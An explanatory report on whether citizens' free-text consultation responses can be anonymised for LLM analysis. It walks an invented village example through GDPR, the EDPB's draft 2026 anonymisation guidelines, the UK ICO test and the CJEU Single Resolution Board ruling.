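# Can free-text citizen submissions be anonymised well enough for processing by large language models?

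## What a citizen submission reveals and how an LLM processes it

A citizen submission is text that a member of the public writes in their own words to a public body, such as a response to a consultation about bus routes, a complaint about a hospital ward, or a comment at the end of a survey. Anonymising a submission means altering it until nobody can work out who wrote it or whom it describes. This protects the writer and takes the text outside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which does not apply to anonymous data.

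Public bodies now give submissions to large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge quantities of text that can sort, summarise and write prose. A public body that does so is the deployer. The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds such software. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates a saving of 50 to 70 per cent of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. By then the department had run 200,000 responses through its tool, totalling more than 8 million words, or around 40 words each.

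### What people write, and why it is not a table

When officials ask for views on a proposal, people often describe what happened to them. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted comments on proposed US federal rules, includes a prompt that makes a model write as an ordinary individual, with first-person accounts of direct experience and of effects on the writer's family or community. The prompt reflects its designer's idea of a commenter, not data on real ones, but real answers look similar. In *Computer-assisted textual analysis of free-text comments*, Swiss cancer patients who could write freely in a survey brought up parts of their lives outside health care that closed questions may miss. The researchers did not publish the comments because the text could compromise the patients' privacy.

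Submissions also describe people who never agreed to appear in them. For example, a complaint can describe a care worker, and a parent's response about school transport can describe a child. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* reports on a UK citizens' jury of 18 members of the public who heard evidence about sharing medical notes. Jurors worried that a patient's notes could contain details of other patients, and that free text identifies people more readily than coded data does. However, none of the 18 reported being uncomfortable when a person and a computer shared the work of removing identifiers.

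The jurors' second worry arises because open text lets each writer choose which facts to reveal. In a table with fixed columns, the designer decides this beforehand. If the columns are age band, region and a yes or no, an official can count how many respondents share each combination, and can widen the age bands if a combination fits only one person. In open text, the same fact can appear as "I am a midwife", as "I deliver the babies here", or only as a hint in a remark about clinic days, so an official can't remove it by deleting a column. The facts also arrive joined together in a story about one person, which is why *Anonymisation for text data*, the UK Data Service's guidance for researchers who deposit interviews and diaries, locates the risk in context and coherence as much as in any single word.

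A deployer usually has both kinds of data together. The consultation on disability benefits that the Incubator for AI studied had 17 questions, followed by a few about the respondent, including whether they had a health condition or disability. If a respondent reports one, that narrows down who could have written their earlier answers.

### One submission, before and after masking

Port Carrow is an invented village of 900 people. One of them answers a consultation on rural buses:

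> My name is Margaret Ellery. I am the only midwife in Port Carrow. I have used a wheelchair since the 2019 ferry accident, and without the 14 bus I cannot reach the Tuesday clinic.

At 34 words, this submission is a little shorter than the Department for Transport's average. The name is its only direct identifier, meaning an item that names or reaches one person on its own. An email address or a phone number would be another. The other details are indirect identifiers, which fit many people alone but may fit only one in combination. There are thousands of midwives and a great many wheelchair users, but very few people are both, and in a village of 900 there is one. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection regulators, gives the example of a street camera that records many passers-by in black suits and many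 walking dogs, but only one person doing both.

Scrubbing means finding identifiers in text and deleting or masking them, usually with software. A tool that masks names and places turns the submission into this:

> My name is [PERSON]. I am the only midwife in [PLACE]. I have used a wheelchair since the 2019 ferry accident, and without the 14 bus I cannot reach the Tuesday clinic.

Anyone in Port Carrow would still know at once who wrote it. Scrubbing real texts leaves similar clues. *A de-identified database of 11,979 verbal autopsy open-ended responses* contains accounts of deaths. The researchers replaced years and the names of hospitals, doctors, patients and places with tags like these, but one account still records that a woman reached the hospital at eight in the evening and received no care until eight the next morning. A nurse on duty that night might well recognise the case.

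Heavier masking also removes useful information. The UK Data Service gives an example in which an editor has replaced every name and place in a passage about someone's first job with an X, leaving it close to useless. It prefers descriptions such as "a local company" or "city in Eastern England", which keep the sense. Margaret Ellery might become "a health worker in a coastal village", but then an official planning bus routes would not know that the village's only midwife depends on one of them.

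A deployer can judge a scrubbing tool by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of the items it should find that it finds, and precision is the share of the items it reports that are correct. Both depend heavily on who drew up the list of things to find. If the list covers names and places, the tool above found two out of two, and its recall is 100 per cent. A careful reader might list seven telling details: the name, the village, the job, the wheelchair, the ferry accident, the bus and the clinic. Against that list, the same output has a recall of two in seven, or 29 per cent. Its precision is 100 per cent in either case, since both things it masked are on both lists. A tool with low precision would also mask harmless words, such as "Tuesday" in a complaint about bin collections.

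A submission's anonymity depends on what the deployer keeps as well as what it masks. If the deployer replaces a name with "respondent 4417" and stores a list linking numbers to names on another system, the submission is pseudonymised, meaning it can be tied to a person only with additional information kept separately. Anonymous data does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, states in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that an organisation still holds personal data if it retains the information that allows identification. Re-identification means working out whom a record describes after someone has removed its identifiers.

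### From upload to quotation

The software differs from one deployer to the next, but the steps are much the same.

Officials first gather the responses from the survey website, the inbox and the post, and somebody loads them into the tool. In *Consult*, a public record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the team says that as of May 2025 it did this by hand and fixed the format without changing any of the free text, so the model received whatever respondents typed. At this point, the officials who collected the raw text and the technical team that loads it can read it, and the company whose computers run the model holds it. DSIT says that neither Microsoft, which hosts the model, nor OpenAI, which made it, can see the data. That claim is about who has access and doesn't depend on what the text contains. The text must still arrive in readable form for the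 model to process it.

Some deployers remove identifying details from submissions before uploading them. Canada.ca's *AI-assisted feedback analysis* tells Canadian government web teams to take out names, email addresses, phone numbers, and account or case numbers first. These are all direct identifiers, so following the advice would remove Margaret Ellery's name from her submission but leave everything else in it.

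Next the model generates themes. The software puts a batch of responses, the question and some background on the policy into a prompt, the written instruction that an LLM receives, and instructs the LLM to identify points that recur. The Department for Transport repeats this several times with the responses in a different order, then has an LLM merge the overlapping results. No human has to read anything until afterwards, when officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list of themes. This takes between one and five hours per hundred responses. The correction is needed because the tool working alone had a recall of 75 per cent, measured against themes that human analysts had found in the same text.

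The department also has the model look for themes that only a few respondents raise but that could matter for policy. An optional setting flags responses that contain personal experiences or a disabled person's perspective. These features are useful for policy but awkward for privacy, because the unusual circumstances that make a submission informative also make its author easy to identify. A tool that searches for rare themes will therefore tend to select Margaret Ellery's response and show it to an official.

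Once officials have agreed on the themes, the software sends each response to the model again with the list and asks which themes the response mentions. The Department for Transport uses several models and counts a theme only if a majority of them identify it. The result is a table with a row for each response, marking the themes it mentions, with the original text still attached.

How many people read raw text at this stage depends on how much checking the deployer wants. The Department for Transport treats the check as optional. For the disability benefits consultation, 125 reviewers went through 87,738 answers one at a time, with each answer shown beside the themes the tool had assigned. The median answer took 19 seconds, and two reviewers independently read each of the first 17,000. So even with an LLM, 125 people saw what claimants wrote about their health. That was an evaluation, and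 routine use would presumably involve fewer reviewers.

Last, officials read the responses and quote from them. The Incubator for AI's tool has a dashboard where policymakers can open the original responses behind a theme, and the Department for Transport expects its report writers to read responses and choose quotations that represent the main views. The Canadian guidance gives part of this job to the model, with a prompt to provide two to five comments per theme, copied exactly as written. The same prompt instructs the model to redact sensitive details or leave the comment out, and the examples given are again names, numbers and addresses.

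Quoting a submission in a published report makes its text public, and practice varies. New Zealand's disability support service, DSS, printed quotations from an online survey word for word, left out any that contained identifying information, and put the respondent's region and connection to the disability community beside each one. The Consultation Institute, a British body for people who run consultations, prefers that officials combine several responses into one sentence, for example about wheelchair users in the outer wards, unless a single quotation adds something unique at minimal risk. The DSS method depends on an official noticing which quotations could identify someone, but an official in a distant capital would not know that Port Carrow has only one midwife unless her submission said so.

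### Who could identify the author

The people who might identify a submitter differ in how much of the submission they see and how much they already know.

The supplier's staff, meaning employees of the company that runs the model or stores the data, may be able to open a lot of text. They are unlikely to know anyone in Port Carrow, but they can search online, and the 2019 ferry accident would be a useful search term. The EDPB includes rogue employees among the people a public body may have to consider.

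An official at the deployer sees the raw text as part of the job and may hold other files on the same person. In Care Opinion's *How confidential is Patient Opinion?*, a post on a British website for stories about health care, a patient described around 2013 what looks like staff linking a submission to such a file. The patient had raised an issue on the site, written privately to managers, and complained through the hospital trust's patient liaison office. The office's reply mentioned that the patient had already received an answer on the website. It is unclear how the office knew, and the managers may simply have passed on the private letter, but linking the complaint to the website post took no special technique.

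A neighbour, relative or employer usually sees only a published quotation, but can combine it with what they already know about the writer. Margaret Ellery's manager knows who runs the Tuesday clinic, and a sentence that mentions the 14 bus could be enough to identify her. Gowie, Tsakalaki and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them*, reviewed 110 sources on sharing interview transcripts and found that recognition by insiders is harder to prevent. Removing names is slow but fairly simple, while an insider can recognise someone from a turn of phrase that the editor had no reason to think significant. Some researchers therefore publish less detail. *Expatriate Nurses’ Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation*, a study of 17 nurses in Saudi hospitals, never attached a nationality, hospital and speciality together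 to a quotation. *Conducting dyadic, relational research about endometriosis*, which drew on interviews with both partners in each couple, omitted even ages and lengths of relationship, since partners who recognised each other's words would learn exactly what the other had said about them.

Publishing a dataset opens it to a much larger group, which includes all of the people above. The deployer cannot choose who downloads the file and, as the ICO points out, can hardly ever take it back. The ICO suggests testing for a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with internet access who is willing to ask around. It adds that the intruder needs some certainty of having the right person, so a lucky guess does not count. Some datasets unintentionally make that certainty easier to reach. *Innovations in scholarly communication*, a worldwide survey of research tools, gave partner universities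 and hospitals the answers from their own people, so each partner already knew where everyone in its file worked. For that reason, the survey removed identifying details from the free-text answers.

A thief sees whatever the deployer stored. If one system holds the original submissions, the answers about disability and the list that links respondent 4417 to Margaret Ellery, masking the copy sent to the LLM does not protect her from a thief who gets into that system.

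## The GDPR test for anonymous text

The GDPR applies to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. A person can be identified indirectly as well as directly, so text may still be personal data after a tool has deleted every name.

The GDPR deals with anonymous data in Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, rather than in an article of its own. SKW Schwarz's *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026) points out that the recital's fifth sentence puts anonymous information outside the principles of data protection. To decide whether information is anonymous under the recital, an assessor must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, whether by the controller or by anybody else. The assessor must take into account the cost, the time and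 the technology involved, including technology still in development. The controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data, which for a consultation is normally the deployer. A transport department therefore can't establish that the bus responses are anonymous just by asking whether its own staff would recognise anyone in them.

### Replacing names with codes

Many deployers replace names with numbers and keep the list that links the two, which makes the data pseudonymised. Article 4(5), as worded in ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation*, requires the controller to keep that list separately and to protect it with technical and organisational measures.

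Under the EDPB's Guidelines 01/2025, a draft from January 2025, pseudonymisation is a safeguard that can help a controller meet its duties but does not remove them. Data that somebody could attribute to a person by using additional information remains personal data (SCL, *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, 2025). So the numbered file is safer if a laptop goes missing, but the deployer still needs a legal basis for using it and must still tell respondents how it uses their words.

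No final version of those guidelines had appeared by the summer of 2026. In *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* (2025), Hunton expected one later in 2025, but Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026) described the work as ongoing in February 2026. In December 2025 the EDPB held an online event to hear views on the Single Resolution Board ruling, in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that coded data can be anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way to decode it. Of the 115 participants, the EDPB (2026) counted 61 from companies and business associations and seven from the public sector, so few came from the kind of bodies that run consultations.

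The scrubbed Port Carrow submission may not even count as pseudonymised. Article 4(5) is written for cases where the controller holds the information needed to identify the person and can keep it secure. Here that information is who the village midwife is, which some 900 people know.

### The draft guidelines of July 2026

The European Data Protection Board's web page *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* explains that pseudonymisation loosens the link between data and a person, while anonymisation makes data unlinkable to any individual. The board's draft Guidelines 02/2026, adopted on 7 July 2026, are less absolute. They update a 2014 opinion by its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the wording can still change.

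Under the EDPB's test, information is anonymous if it does not relate to a natural person, or if the person it relates to is neither identified nor identifiable.

Information can relate to someone by its content, its purpose or its effect, so more of a consultation relates to individuals than one might expect. Suppose a respondent writes that the 14 bus always leaves early on Tuesdays. The comment is about a bus, but if the depot manager uses it to check up on the Tuesday driver, it also relates to the driver. Similarly, in an EDPB example, taxi location data relates to drivers when it shows who is taking a break.

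Under the EDPB's definition, a person is identified when someone can distinguish them from others in a given context and so treat them differently, even without learning their name. For example, a clinic manager who reads a submission, thinks "that's the midwife in the wheelchair" and changes the rota has identified the writer.

The likelihood of identification can be above zero, but the EDPB, following the Court of Justice, requires it to be insignificant in reality, for example because identification would be impossible or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. This matters for free text because nobody could prove that no reader anywhere would recognise the person a paragraph describes. Someone still has to judge whether the likelihood is insignificant, and the draft offers two ways of doing so.

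Under the simplified approach, the deployer asks whether anyone could re-identify a writer, ignoring differences in what people know or can obtain. The scrubbed Port Carrow submission fails. The approach is cautious, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* says it may be overly restrictive. The EDPB does not present it as a second legal standard, so a campaigner cannot cite a failure under it as proof that a deployer broke the law.

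The contextual approach follows the legal test more closely. The deployer lists the parties who might get the text and considers what each could realistically do with it, so the same text can be anonymous for one party and personal for another. The deployer may overlook somebody and wrongly conclude that the text is anonymous. In the EDPB's worked example, a research institute holds a table of patient data behind strong security. The institute accepts that the table might leak, but judges it extremely unlikely that the leak would reach people who know the patients, so it leaves those people out of the assessment. A deployer could similarly argue that a stolen file of bus responses is unlikely to reach people in Port Carrow.

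That argument holds only while the file is kept internal. Once officials quote a response in a published report, the neighbours and the press can read it. The EDPB cites OC v Commission, a case about whether a press release contained personal data. The court reasoned that press releases are meant for journalists, including investigative journalists with better research skills than most people, so the assessment had to consider what they could find out.

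Leaving the neighbours off the list of recipients may not be enough. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, makes this point about genetic data, where someone can use relatives' genetic information to identify a person in a dataset even if the relatives never receive it. Local knowledge can be used in a similar way. If the parish newsletter once thanked the midwife for returning to work after the ferry accident, a stranger can use it to identify her in the file, even if no villager ever sees the file.

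The draft gives little weight to two common reassurances. The first is that nobody would bother to identify the people behind the submissions. The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to demonstrate and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident. An official from Port Carrow, for example, could recognise someone without trying to. The second is that the contract forbids re-identification. The EDPB allows contract terms to support technical measures but does not treat them like a legal prohibition, because the parties can revise or ignore them. It does, however, generally assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, such as earlier break-ins at similar organisations.

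### Three criteria, one bus response

The EDPB proposes three technical criteria for anonymity: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that passes all three is safely anonymous. If it fails one, it needs further analysis, which may still show that it is anonymous. The text tested here is Margaret Ellery's submission with her name and village masked.

**No Record Isolation.** Data passes if it contains no unique combination of attributes relating to a single individual. The deployer can test this using only the file. A record means everything in the file known to relate to the same person, so Margaret Ellery's record includes her answers to all the other questions and any boxes she ticked about her region or disability. The more information a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. Her masked sentence alone fails the test, because no other respondent's record will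 contain the same combination of a midwife, a wheelchair, a 2019 accident and a Tuesday clinic.

Hardly any free text would pass, though. Two people who both want a later bus will word it differently, and the only responses that match exactly are copied campaign templates. The EDPB seems to have anticipated this. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes an example from the draft in which a cinema asks customers thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing in the answers links them to an identifiable person, so the data can still be anonymous.

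This example helps deployers a good deal, because it means that distinctive wording alone does not make a response personal data under the draft. It doesn't help Margaret Ellery's deployer, though. A cinemagoer's answers are unique in the file but don't show who is unique outside it, whereas Ellery wrote that she is the only midwife in her village, so anyone who identifies the village can identify her.

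**No Linkage.** Data passes if nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset, according to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026). In the draft's example, a board game shop strips customers' details from its purchase records, but someone can still match the combinations of games to a public website where people list the games they own.

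For Port Carrow, the local news serves the same purpose as that website. A report of the 2019 ferry accident would tell a stranger which village it was, and the clinic's staff page might identify the midwife. Masking the place name doesn't help, because the accident and the bus number also identify the village. The deployer could change the reference to "an accident some years ago", which would remove the best search term. It is difficult to say how vague the text must be, and the EDPB warns that inexact data can leak information in unexpected ways.

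In its draft, the EDPB considers data likely to pass this criterion if nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it does not correlate with similar information about the same person in other contexts. It gives answers to an opinion survey as a possible example, provided that, among other conditions, they contain no demographic data that someone might trace back to an individual. "The 14 should run later on Sundays" fits that description well, and a large consultation presumably contains thousands of similar answers.

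Much depends on the proviso, however. A survey designer can leave out questions on age and disability, but can't stop respondents from volunteering the answers in an open box, as Margaret Ellery does twice in one sentence. Some people will also have said the same thing in a letter to the local paper or a post on the village page, so their opinion is already in another dataset. Text that passes No Linkage must still meet the other two criteria.

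Data meets the **no inference** criterion if nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights and interests, and if it depends on the data in question rather than on general knowledge. In the EDPB's example, someone reads that green is a popular colour and concludes that Connor likes green. The criterion is still met because this conclusion about Connor comes from a fact about people in general.

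One way to test an inference is to produce the data twice, once with the person's record and once without, and see whether the inference still holds. Without Margaret Ellery's submission, the other responses may well show that wheelchair users in villages depend on buses. A reader could apply that to her, but it would be general knowledge. With her submission in the file, her manager can infer that she will miss the Tuesday clinic if the council cuts the number 14 bus. That could affect how the manager treats her, and only her own words support it, so the scrubbed text fails the test.

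The criterion also applies to the output of the analysis, including summaries that quote no one. The EDPB describes a company where team members rate their line manager without giving their names. The manager sees only how many people chose each score, but if the whole team took part and nobody gave a score above three, the manager knows what each of them thinks. An LLM's table of themes can reveal individual views in the same way. If a trust consults the eight nurses on a ward and the table shows eight responses under "poor management", the ward manager knows that all of them complained about management.

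### One traceable writer is enough

A deployer that fails a criterion must ask whether the weakness lets somebody pick out a real person precisely and confidently enough to treat them differently. The lawyers Fritz and Pfleger (2026) read this as ruling out speculative guesses without requiring mathematical certainty. The EDPB gives the example of someone who infers the salaries of all staff in a large organisation and gets one right with real confidence, but cannot tell which. That technique does not count because it identifies nobody.

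The draft treats a re-identification technique as successful even if it works against only one individual in a large dataset, provided the person using it can tell that it worked. It calls a dataset anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. If some people remain identifiable, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless the controller handles the identifiable and anonymous parts separately.

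This is probably the hardest rule in the document to apply to free text. The UK's disability benefits consultation produced 87,738 answers. If scrubbing protected 99.9 per cent of them, about 88 would still be traceable to someone, often a person with an unusual life, and the file would be personal data. A tool's high average success rate therefore does not show that a file is anonymous.

Under the exception for separate handling, a deployer could pull out the responses that describe unusual circumstances, treat those as personal data, and treat the plain opinions as anonymous. To find those responses, a person or a program has to check every response for anything that could identify someone. A tool that only masks names and places does not do this.

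Machines are also getting better at re-identifying people. The EDPB observes that most documented re-identification techniques already run on ordinary hardware within a reasonable time. Gathering the extra information has been the harder part when it is spread across many places, but the board expects AI to reduce that effort wherever the sources are public. It singles out agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks of many steps, such as a web search, without a person directing each step. Working out who wrote the Port Carrow response might take a curious person an hour. Until recently, it was fair to argue that the risk was small because nobody would spend an hour on each of 20,000 responses to a bus consultation. An agent could work through them all, so that argument now depends on the price of running one.

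The test accounts for foreseeable technology from the start. If the risk of identification later stops being insignificant, anonymous data becomes personal again and the controller is responsible for what it does with it. A deployer therefore cannot rely on the text having been anonymous when it was scrubbed. The EDPB does not expect organisations that relied on the 2014 opinion to redo their assessments, but it recommends that anyone holding anonymised data periodically recheck the risk.

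### Duties while scrubbing, and what to call the result

Scrubbing is itself processing of personal data, because the tool has to handle names, illnesses and addresses to remove them. The GDPR therefore applies, and the EDPB requires a legal basis under Article 6. If the submissions contain special category data, such as health data, the controller also needs an exemption under Article 9(2). Margaret Ellery's response probably contains health data, because it mentions a wheelchair and an accident.

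This need not be hard to satisfy. The EDPB presumes that the legal basis for the consultation also covers the anonymisation if both belong to the same activity and serve the same purpose. A department can rely on that presumption when it anonymises bus responses to analyse them, but cannot assume it applies when the purpose is different, such as releasing a research dataset or giving the responses to a software company for testing. In either case, the EDPB wants the controller to document the process, including its tests of the result, and to keep the documents.

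Controllers should tell people that their personal data will be anonymised, and should avoid words such as "anonymous", "de-identified" or "de-personalised" if individuals are still identifiable. A privacy notice promising that "all responses are anonymised before analysis" would be wrong if the software masks only names and phone numbers. Fritz and Pfleger suggest that "pseudonymised" will often be the correct term.

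*Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Italian regulator fined IQVIA, a health data company, €7M over records from 800 family doctors that the company had called anonymous. The records kept one fixed code per patient, which the regulator believed made re-identification possible. IQVIA has 120 days to rebuild the data flow or let the doctors do it. These were coded records rather than free text, but a consultation file that keeps the same respondent number across years of surveys would have the same weakness.

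The EDPB's consultation on the draft also collects submissions, and the board leaves contributors to remove most of the personal data themselves. It publishes the comments on its website. Contributors can tick a box to keep their name, country and employer out of the published table, but they must confirm that they have removed any personal data they don't want published. The EDPB does not alter the files they attach, and it warns them that a file's hidden properties may contain their name. Law firms and trade associations can manage this. A villager answering a bus survey would delete her name but still mention that she is the only midwife, because she sees that as the reason people should listen to her.

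### The UK's motivated intruder

Much of the consultation software described so far belongs to the UK government, which answers to the ICO rather than the EDPB. UK law kept the GDPR's definition of personal data after Brexit. For information to count as anonymous, the ICO wants the risk of identification to be sufficiently remote, which is close to the EDPB's "insignificant". It also accepts that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

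The ICO adds the idea of a motivated intruder, a reasonably competent person who starts with no prior knowledge but can use the internet, libraries and public records. It does not assume that this person has hacking skills or specialist equipment, or would commit burglary.

Given the scrubbed Port Carrow text, such an intruder would search for the ferry accident, find the village and ask in the shop. The shopkeeper's answer would identify the person without guesswork, so the text also fails the UK test.

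The ICO assumes that the intruder is motivated, and the EDPB does not let a controller rely on people's lack of interest, so the two regulators treat motive in much the same way. They differ more over who might try to identify someone. The EDPB's list of people who may matter, depending on the case, includes friends, colleagues and neighbours, who already know things, as well as cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. Suppose a hospital complaint mentions "the night the lift stuck with the blue trolley inside". A stranger has nothing to search for, but the porter on that shift knows exactly who was there. Under the EDPB's draft, the porter counts if the complaint might reach them, for example in a published report. Under the ICO's test, the stranger would have to find the porter first, so a text with clues that only insiders would understand may pass more easily.

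The ICO's version of the test is practical because a deployer can carry it out. The deployer can give a colleague fifty scrubbed responses and a day online, then count how many respondents the colleague can name. The colleague should now have an AI agent to help, since a reasonably competent person in 2026 can use one.

### Too strict, or too loose

Pinsent Masons welcomed the EDPB's draft as "a structured and practical test" and said that following its steps will materially reduce the risk of a breach. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) finds the draft stricter in several respects than the position many organisations have been working from, partly because it gives contracts little weight and partly because a processor, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf, must judge whether the data is anonymous from the controller's position.

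*Anonymisation After SRB* (digidata, 2026), a newsletter essay, supports the contextual approach, yet calls the draft "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard". It says the draft does not specify when to use each technique, how often to reassess, or who is responsible once the data has been passed on. The draft's long list of possible attackers could also lead a small organisation to assume the worst. The essay argues that the EDPB undervalues contracts backed by access controls, logging and audits. It proposes that when a controller uses recognised methods and independent audit, the output should be presumed anonymous for defined recipients unless others rebut the presumption.

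The EDPB already answers the point about attackers in a footnote to the draft, where it explains that not every perspective needs to be considered in every case. In consultations, the attackers who matter are usually neighbours, managers and colleagues, who read the reports because they are about their own bus service or hospital. The complaint about missing techniques has more force here. A council officer with 3,000 comments and a deadline will learn from the draft which questions to ask, but very little about how to answer them for a paragraph of prose.

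Privacy campaigners have the opposite worry. *Context Is Not a Loophole* (digidata, 2026) recounts objections from groups such as noyb and EDRi to the European Commission's proposal to rewrite the GDPR's definition of personal data, and to the interpretation of the Single Resolution Board ruling behind the proposal. noyb saw "very little room" for exempting pseudonyms from the law. These objections came before the draft, but they also apply to its premise that data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. If that premise holds, a company might escape the law by arranging not to hold the key that links pseudonyms to people.

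The essay replies that the test in Recital 26 has always been who could realistically identify whom, and that the rule on processors stops a controller from escaping the GDPR by outsourcing. It also argues that a law which treats nearly all data as personal gives organisations less reason to anonymise, so they keep the richer data. The reply is convincing where a deployer hires a company to run an LLM, because the deployer can identify the writers and the comments are therefore personal data for both. It is less reassuring where a deployer gives scrubbed comments to an independent body for that body's own purposes, because the outcome then depends on how carefully someone assessed what that body could find out.

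The EDPB has also been accused of looseness in its own conduct. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports criticism of a letter the board sent in May 2026 about a plan to make Google share search data with its rivals. The letter accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for click data that the board itself called highly unique, but two months later the draft gave contracts only a supporting role. Talus (2026), the board's chair, had cautioned in connection with the letter that the measures were specific to that legal setting and might not be sufficient to achieve anonymisation elsewhere. The letter therefore gives a deployer little support for relying on its own contract.

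According to the same letter, anonymisation under the Google plan covers only the person who typed the search, and the GDPR still applies in full to other people whose personal data appears in what is shared. The same distinction applies to submissions. Even if the deployer perfectly hides the patient who wrote a hospital complaint, the text is still personal data about the nurse it describes, for anyone who can work out which nurse that was.

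## The Single Resolution Board case: consultation comments sent to a contractor

The closest legal precedent for an LLM consultation is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU body, asked people who had invested in the bank for comments. It replaced their identities with codes and gave some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte to assess. A ministry that sends coded responses to an LLM supplier does much the same thing.

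### How the comments reached Deloitte

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU body that deals with failing banks. On 7 June 2017 it wrote down or converted Banco Popular's shares and some of its debt, and sold the bank to Banco Santander. It then had to decide whether to compensate the shareholders and creditors, based on whether they would have done better in an ordinary insolvency. Deloitte valued the difference. Before making a final decision, the SRB invited the people affected to comment.

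People first had to register, with proof of identity and proof that they had owned the shares or debt. In November 2018 the SRB sent those who qualified a personal link to an online form with seven questions and limited space for answers. Software gave each comment a random 33-character code. The staff who read the comments could not see the registration records or the key that linked codes to people. The SRB kept the key so that it could prove in court, if necessary, that it had considered every comment.

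The 2,855 participants submitted 23,822 comments. Two algorithms marked 20,101 of these, or 84 per cent, as identical, and the SRB analysed only the earliest copy of each. It then set aside comments that could not affect the outcome and sorted the rest by theme. On 17 June 2019 it gave Deloitte the 1,104 comments about the valuation, through a secure server that only the Deloitte staff working on them could access. Because Deloitte received one copy of each comment, it could not tell how many people had sent it.

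EDRi's *When data relate to us* calls this dataset unusual because the SRB had grouped and coded the comments to stop anyone singling out a person within a theme. A department that uploads every response as typed does no such grouping or coding. The seven questions about a bank valuation also probably led people to reveal less about their lives than a question about rural buses would.

### Five complaints about a privacy notice

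In late 2019 people who had filled in the form sent five complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for the EU's own institutions. They objected that the SRB's privacy statement had not told them that Deloitte and Banco Santander would receive their data. They did not allege that anyone at Deloitte had recognised them.

The EDPS reprimanded the SRB on 24 June 2020 for leaving Deloitte out of the statement. The SRB asked for a review, explaining how it had handled the comments and arguing that what Deloitte received was not personal data. On 24 November 2020 the EDPS replaced the reprimand with a milder decision. He still found a breach but imposed no sanction because of the SRB's precautions, and he recommended that future notices list every recipient.

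The SRB challenged this decision in the EU's General Court, which annulled it on 26 April 2023. The court held that the EDPS had assumed that opinions relate to the people who hold them, without examining the content, purpose or effect of the comments. It also held that he should have considered whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view.

The EDPS appealed with the support of the EDPB, while the European Commission backed the SRB. On 4 September 2025 the CJEU set the General Court's judgment aside, rejecting both of its reasons, but agreed with the SRB that coded data is not always personal. Lawyers still disagree about what the case means for contractors.

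The SRB is subject to a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data essentially as the GDPR does, and the CJEU interprets the two definitions alike. The ruling therefore also matters to national ministries and town councils.

### Opinions relate to their authors

The CJEU held that personal opinions express a person's thinking and so are "necessarily closely linked" to that person. The EDPS could therefore conclude, without further analysis, that the comments related to the people who wrote them. The judges relied on *Nowak*, an earlier case about a professional exam, where the court had found that an examiner's comments on a script relate to the examiner as well as to the candidate.

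A deployer therefore cannot argue that a comment such as "The 14 should run later on Sundays" is only about a bus. It is also the writer's opinion, so it relates to the writer, and whether it is personal data depends only on whether anyone can identify them. In the SRB case both sides accepted that the comments were opinions. A purely factual response, such as a note that the timetable at one stop is out of date, may still need the older analysis of content, purpose and effect.

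### Coded comments can be personal for one holder and not another

The CJEU rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data is personal data for everybody as long as a key exists somewhere. The judges reasoned that assessing who could realistically identify someone would be pointless if the existence of a key settled the matter. They cited OC v Commission, in which they had examined whether readers of a press release could identify the person it described, even though the body that published it obviously knew who that was.

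The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could not undo the coding while it had control of the comments, and the SRB's measures also prevented it from attributing comments to people in any other way, including by cross-checking them against other information.

The condition about cross-checking is by far the harder one to meet with free text, because a code replaces the name attached to a comment but not the comment's wording. If the council sent Margaret Ellery's response to a supplier under a random code, the mention of the ferry accident would still identify her, so the response would be personal data for the supplier too, however well the council guarded the key. The ruling helps a recipient only with comments whose wording identifies nobody.

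The CJEU also did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. It held only that the SRB's measures "may" have had that effect. The judges did not need to examine the EDPS's argument that nothing stopped Deloitte from identifying the commenters. Some summaries go further than the ruling. Van Overstraeten, Fraeyman and colleagues (2025), in *CJEU Clarifies Concepts of Personal and Pseudonomysed Data*, write that the court concluded the comments were not personal data for Deloitte. The court made no such finding, so a ministry could not accurately cite the case for it.

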